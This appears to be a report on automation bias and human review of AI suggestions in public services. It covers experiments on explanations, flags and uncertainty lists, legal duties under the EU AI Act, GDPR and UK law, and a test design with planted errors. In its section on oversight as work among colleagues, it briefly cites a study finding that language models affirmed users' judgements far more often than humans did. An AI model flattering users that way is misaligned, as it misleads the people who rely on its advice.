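An explanation could make checking easier. If a program suggests "kidnap" and highlights the caller's words about a demand for money, the call-handler can judge the evidence in a second or two. But an explanation can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing, as it may have done for the reviewers of classified documents at Sandia. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

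The saved-effort account can explain both effects. In the earlier example, where 6% of suggestions were wrong, checking was worthwhile if the harm from a wrong entry was at least 18.5 times the effort of a check. An explanation that halved the effort of checking would lower this threshold to about 9. If it also led the operator to believe that only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the threshold would rise to about 28, and the operator would have less reason to check than before.

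*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a decision in which people weigh effort against benefits. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues, provides evidence that explanations can help. In one of its two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most, followed by partial explanations, which de Jong and colleagues hoped would make people think harder, and then no explanations.

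*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer displays and written explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in more than two thirds of those cases.

A likely reason for the difference is that people can test the explanation themselves by adding up the lengths of a path or looking at a misspelt word. An explanation of a suggested occupation code can likewise point to words in the job description. A list of factors behind a child's risk score is harder to test, because a caseworker cannot tell whether the program weighted each factor correctly. Operators on live calls have time to read a highlighted phrase, but probably not a paragraph of reasons.

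### Raising a flag instead of giving an instruction

The wording of advice may also affect how readily people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) had people decide how to respond to mental health emergencies with advice from AI. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, a biased version of the AI was more likely to recommend police help when the person in crisis was African American or Muslim. Some participants received an instruction, such as to call the police, while others saw only a flag for a perceived risk of violence.

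The biased instructions strongly influenced participants, but their decisions were more likely to stay unbiased when they saw only flags. A flag leaves the operator to decide what the risk means for the case, and takes no longer to read than an instruction. But operators may also make less use of a flag when it is right, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done.

Making advice less direct does not always help people reject it when it is bad. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested lists of treatments to consider or to avoid for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Good and poor lists shifted participants' choices by amounts that did not differ significantly. When the AI advised against a high-quality plan, the share of decisions favouring the plans it named fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The experiment used only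 three cases with good advice and three with poor advice, so it could have missed a difference.

### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

Operators may also accept wrong suggestions because they do not expect the machine to make errors. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to select job applicants with the help of a program that analysed the applications. One group received general information about the program, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision.

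The group that learned about errors checked the program's output more thoroughly, but reminding people of their responsibility had no such effect. People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but this does not prove that the warning improved the selections, because careful people may do both. The cockpit research had also found some benefit from training about errors, but no clear benefit from making pilots accountable. This may be because a warning about errors gives people something to look for, while a reminder of responsibility only makes mistakes matter more to them.

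Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing data in a less condensed form. Participants who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the screen that displayed it. They may have checked less, or just had less to read.

Warnings should be most useful when they show operators where errors are most likely. Suppose a program makes 1,000 suggestions, 800 in categories where it is right 95% of the time and 200 in categories where it is right 70% of the time. It makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. At one minute per check, checking everything takes 1,000 minutes, while checking only the weaker categories takes 200 minutes and covers 60% of the errors. To choose which suggestions to check in this way, an operator needs to know the program's accuracy by category, not just that it is 90% accurate overall.

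Operators may not learn the same thing from experience. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after every trial whether an AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change.

Some of this stability is reasonable. Biswas and colleagues compare people's estimates with

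new estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

where *S* is the number of past cases that the old estimate is worth. For someone who starts at 80% with *S* = 10, one success raises the estimate to about 82% and one failure lowers it to about 73%. A person might not bother to report a change of 2 points, but a failure should usually produce a visible one. Most operators in live work also never learn whether a suggestion was right. An office that has measured its program's errors by category can put that information in a short briefing and repeat it on the screen when a weak category comes up.

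### A longer list when the program is unsure

A single suggestion can hide how uncertain the program is, but showing the program's confidence has achieved little in several experiments. In the meal experiment, a statement of the AI's confidence was no more effective than an explanation alone, and the confidence flags in the study by Levy and colleagues had no noticeable effect on corrections. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which confidence displays made people's trust more accurate without guaranteeing better decisions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people rely less on a language model that expresses doubt in the first person. This lower reliance helps only if enough of the doubtful answers are wrong.

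*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers* (Lee and Byon, 2023) varies the number of suggestions instead. Officers who answer South Korea's 112 police line assign each report to one of 58 categories, such as robbery, fraud or a traffic accident. An existing program classifies the report from the officer's typed summary, so it can repeat the officer's misunderstandings. The new program uses an automatic transcript during the call. It shows a short list of categories when the classification is fairly certain and a longer one when it is not. This is meant to prompt the officer to ask the caller more specific questions.

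The program estimates how strongly the conversation supports each category and expresses this as a *belief* between 0 and 1. The beliefs add up to 1 together with a remainder that represents missing evidence. From the beliefs it calculates *dissonance*, a measure of conflicting evidence. When only two categories have any support, the formula reduces to

dissonance = 2 × the smaller belief

If "kidnap" and "missing person" each had a belief of 0.4 for the mother's call, dissonance would be 0.8 and the list would tend to be longer. With beliefs of 0.7 and 0.1, dissonance would be only 0.2. Dissonance alone cannot identify a call with hardly any evidence, since two beliefs of 0.05 give a value of 0.1. The program also uses the probability of each category, which may identify such calls, but Lee and Byon do not give the exact rule for the length of the list.

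In the technical evaluation, which used 17,218 real reports, the program's accuracy was 83%. A simpler version, also working from transcripts but without the uncertainty estimate, reached 65%. Adding the estimate raised accuracy to 72%, and adding details such as the time of the report raised it to 80%. Training on conversations cut to different lengths, to resemble calls still in progress, raised it to 83%. The average score with every category counted equally was lower, at 78%, which suggests that the program did worse on some of the less common categories.

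Lee and Byon do not say who assigned the categories treated as correct. If the original officers did, the 83% could include agreement with their mistakes. They also do not report how often the list contained the right category, how long the list usually was, or how soon in a call it became reliable.

No call-takers took part in the evaluation, so the expected benefit is still a hypothesis. A longer list might prompt a useful question, but it might also distract the call-taker from the caller. The study by Levy and colleagues is mildly encouraging because people often searched further when the list lacked a correct label, but they were labelling written notes with no caller waiting.

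Officers may also feel they have to choose one of the categories on the screen. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of answers in which people withheld judgement fell by about 16 percentage points when they received advice. A list of possible crimes should therefore include an option such as "not yet clear", so the officer can keep asking questions.

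### What fits into seconds and what needs minutes

The extra time in the table comes from the experiments where they measured or imposed it. The other figures are estimates.

| Remedy | Extra time for the operator | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the operator's answer from the program | None | All |
| Raise a flag instead of giving an instruction | None | Live calls and slower work |
| Highlight the evidence for a suggestion | 1–2 seconds | Live calls and slower work |
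| Lengthen the list when the program is unsure | A few seconds | Live calls, after a test with call-takers |
| Answer first, with a message only on disagreement | About 5 seconds on average | Live calls and slower work |
| Warn about weak categories | A short briefing, then about a minute per check | Interviews and documents; on calls, one extra question |
| Wait before seeing the suggestion | 30 seconds | Doubtful documents |
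| Ask about the suggestion's assumptions | About a minute | Interviews and difficult documents |
| Answer first, then compare in full | 1–1.5 minutes | Diagnoses, interviews and case files |

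## Legal duties of human review and how to test it

An office that adopts one of these designs may also have legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Data protection law in the EU and the UK protects people when a machine makes an important decision about them without real human involvement.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act puts its main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

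- understand its capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- stop the system

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The provider only has to enable awareness of it, and might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, training about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 14 has no equivalent clause on under-reliance.

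Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act concentrates on providers, although the office using the system controls many of the causes of automation bias, such as workload and deadlines. Article 26(2) requires the office to ensure that its reviewers have competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*. But it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many errors reviewers may miss.

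A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Separate checks may work better than shared ones, since pairs of students who shared a cockpit in Skitka's study did no better than students flying alone.

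None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include migration, asylum and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Annex III also lists systems that classify emergency calls.

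### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. Bank employees formally decided on each loan. But according to *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), they systematically relied on the score, so the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision. The same reasoning might apply to a dialect report if asylum officers nearly always followed it.

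The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, as the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026. Uber has appealed. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how much human review is enough.

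The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article remains in force until the negotiations produce a new law.

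### The British test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

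Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also settle particular cases through regulations, which Parliament must approve. Similar rules for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects.

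The intelligence services face a much weaker test. The rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to their decisions if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An operator who accepted every suggestion without reviewing it would satisfy that test, but should fail the ordinary one.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects a reviewer to assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system, and have both the authority and the practical ability to change the outcome. Every decision must be reviewed, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Someone who only enters the data a machine uses to decide does not count as a reviewer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

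Many registration entries fall outside these rules. For example, an occupation code in a statistical survey normally has no significant effect on the person it describes, but an entry about an asylum seeker's nationality may have one if a later decision relies on it.

*Humans in the lead* (LOTI, 2026), a report for London's public sector, describes two legal roles for human review. Review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a duty under wider data protection law. The first role gives offices a reason to call their review meaningful, because the special safeguards for solely automated decisions then no longer apply. If that description is wrong, the person affected gets neither a proper review nor the right to demand one afterwards.

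In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) sees a similar incentive in the United States. Federal policy requires safeguards when an AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. The Department of Homeland Security has argued that several of its tools fall outside this definition because staff do not fully rely on them. One of them alerts border agents when a surveillance tower detects a person. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The agents also have no chance to review anything the tower fails to flag.

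### Whether reviewers can do what the law assumes

Supporters of these rules argue that a trained person with the power to override a machine can catch its mistakes. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did so when risk scores were too low, helped by the family's records and the authority to decide. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly judges oversight by the reviewer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She also cautions against assuming that human involvement automatically makes decisions safer or fairer (Leiden University, 2026).

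Ben Green argued in 2022 that such policies assume an ability people have not shown, and that they let agencies adopt faulty programs and then shift the blame to the operator. Barot describes a 2019 experiment by Green and colleagues in which people estimated the risk that defendants would reoffend. When shown an algorithm's score, they did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge its performance or their own. The participants were online workers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about trained staff.

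Blame can also change how operators behave. Let *q* be the probability that a suggestion is wrong, *A* the blame for accepting a wrong one and *B* the blame for overriding a right one. With two categories, an operator who wants to minimise blame overrides only if

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If managers blame operators equally for overriding a correct suggestion and accepting a wrong one, operators will override any suggestion they think is more likely wrong than right. If managers treat a mistaken override as three times as serious, operators need to be more than 75% sure that a suggestion is wrong before overriding it, so they would accept some suggestions they thought were probably wrong. Barot makes the related point that when an office attributes responsibility to the algorithm, departing from its advice can seem risky.

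Operators are not always to blame for accepting a wrong suggestion. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, consider it plausible to call an operator negligent for following a machine without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach. But they would not call an error automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it. Responsibility then lies with whoever set the workload.

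Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, goes further than Green and argues against human oversight. He contends that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the machine less when its advice would help most. He therefore argues that decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the machine. Such a policy reduces errors only if the machine is more accurate on those cases. It could also turn a reviewed decision into a solely automated one, which would have legal consequences.

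The evidence supports Green's objection to assuming that human review works, but the Allegheny results show that it can work under some conditions. Green proposed that agencies justify both a program and its planned oversight with evidence, and obtain democratic approval, before adopting the program. To do this, agencies need a way to measure whether review works in a particular office.

### Review as work among colleagues

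Laws and experiments mostly treat oversight as something one operator does at one screen. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight also depends on relations among people. Professionals learn to judge cases partly by discussing them with one another, and a confident score or fluent text may make them less likely to ask a colleague. Operators also need contact with developers, who can fix the faults operators find, and with the people their decisions affect.

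Banks supports the first point with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. That study did not measure errors in registration, and Banks's argument as a whole is a theory rather than a tested intervention. The argument is consistent with results at Penda Health, where clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after colleagues began coaching them, though other measures may have helped.

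An office that accepts Banks's argument would give operators time to discuss doubtful suggestions and a way to report repeated errors to the developers. It would also have to test operators under normal working conditions, with colleagues available if they usually are.

### Why an override rate is not enough

The share of suggestions that operators override is the easiest evidence of human review to collect, and a very low share can be a legal warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the machine and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because reviewers should routinely agree with a machine that is nearly always right.

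In a hypothetical example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases with two possible categories. In each office, the program classifies 900 cases correctly, and staff override 10% of its suggestions.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right suggestions replaced | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 | 90 |
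| Wrong entries in the final record | 40 | 180 |

Without any review, the record would contain 100 wrong entries. Office A's staff remove 60 of them, while Office B's staff add 80. The general relation is

final error rate = *e* + *v* − 2*g*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *v* is the override rate and *g* is the share of all cases in which an override corrects a machine error. When *e* and *v* are both 10%, the final error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending entirely on *g*.

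A target for overrides would make matters worse. Staff who had to override 10% of suggestions could meet the target by picking cases at random, which would produce Office B's results. Agreement between the program and the final record is no better a measure, because it rises when operators miss more of the program's mistakes.

### A test with planted errors

To find *g*, an office needs to know the right answers. Regulators have not settled how to test human review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a challenge even to define when oversight is effective or when reviewers recognise automation bias. But an agency can combine methods that researchers already use:

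1. **Copy closed cases into a training version of the software.** A planted error then cannot reach anyone's real record. The sample should include enough cases from rare categories and small groups of applicants.
2. **Obtain expert labels.** Two experts classify each case separately, without seeing the program's suggestion or the entry on file, and a third settles disagreements. Cases with no clear answer go into a separate report.
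3. **Plant wrong suggestions.** Most suggestions stay correct, but some contain mistakes of the kind the program really makes. For an alerting program, the testers also suppress some alerts that should appear.
4. **Record two answers.** The operator enters a category, sees the advice and then makes a final entry.
5. **Score the final entries against the expert labels.** The results for right and wrong suggestions stay separate, and the agency counts negative consultations as well as corrected errors.

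A psychiatry experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which Barot describes, shows why separate scores are necessary. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, with or without a program's recommendation. Overall, they performed about equally well either way. But when the program's recommendation differed from an expert panel's choice, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who did not.

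Asking operators to answer before they see the machine's advice can protect them from wrong advice. If the office normally shows suggestions immediately, step 4 may therefore make its staff look more independent than they are. The agency should use the normal screen for a random half of the cases and have other operators classify those same cases without advice for comparison.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often operators accept wrong suggestions, but it makes the test longer. With 100 wrong suggestions, an acceptance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and with 400 the margin falls to about 5. Repeated answers from the same few operators make both margins wider. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, a test with 400 errors requires 4,000 cases, or 200 hours of work at three minutes per case. If 30% are wrong, the test takes about 67 hours,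 but operators are more likely to become suspicious.

As in the mammogram experiment, a high rate of planted errors also makes overall accuracy look worse than it would be in live work. The agency can correct for this by using the program's real error rate in the joint-accuracy formula, provided that operators would be as alert in live work as in the test.

The agency should also randomly assign comparable cases to quiet and busy sessions, then report results by group and workload. In this invented table, each row covers 100 asylum files that received a wrong suggestion.

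| Applicant's dialect and workload | Wrong before advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common dialect, quiet session | 12 | 20 |
| Common dialect, busy session | 18 | 28 |
| Rare dialect, quiet session | 20 | 32 |
| Rare dialect, busy session | 26 | 56 |
| All 400 files | 76 | 136 |

The wrong suggestions added 60 errors, half of them in files of applicants with rare dialects during busy sessions. The agency could withhold the program's suggestions for rare dialects, or give officers more time for those files, and then repeat the test. Either would be a better first response than retraining every officer. The agency should tell staff that such tests take place, and keep the results out of individual appraisals so that officers have less reason to work differently when they suspect a test.
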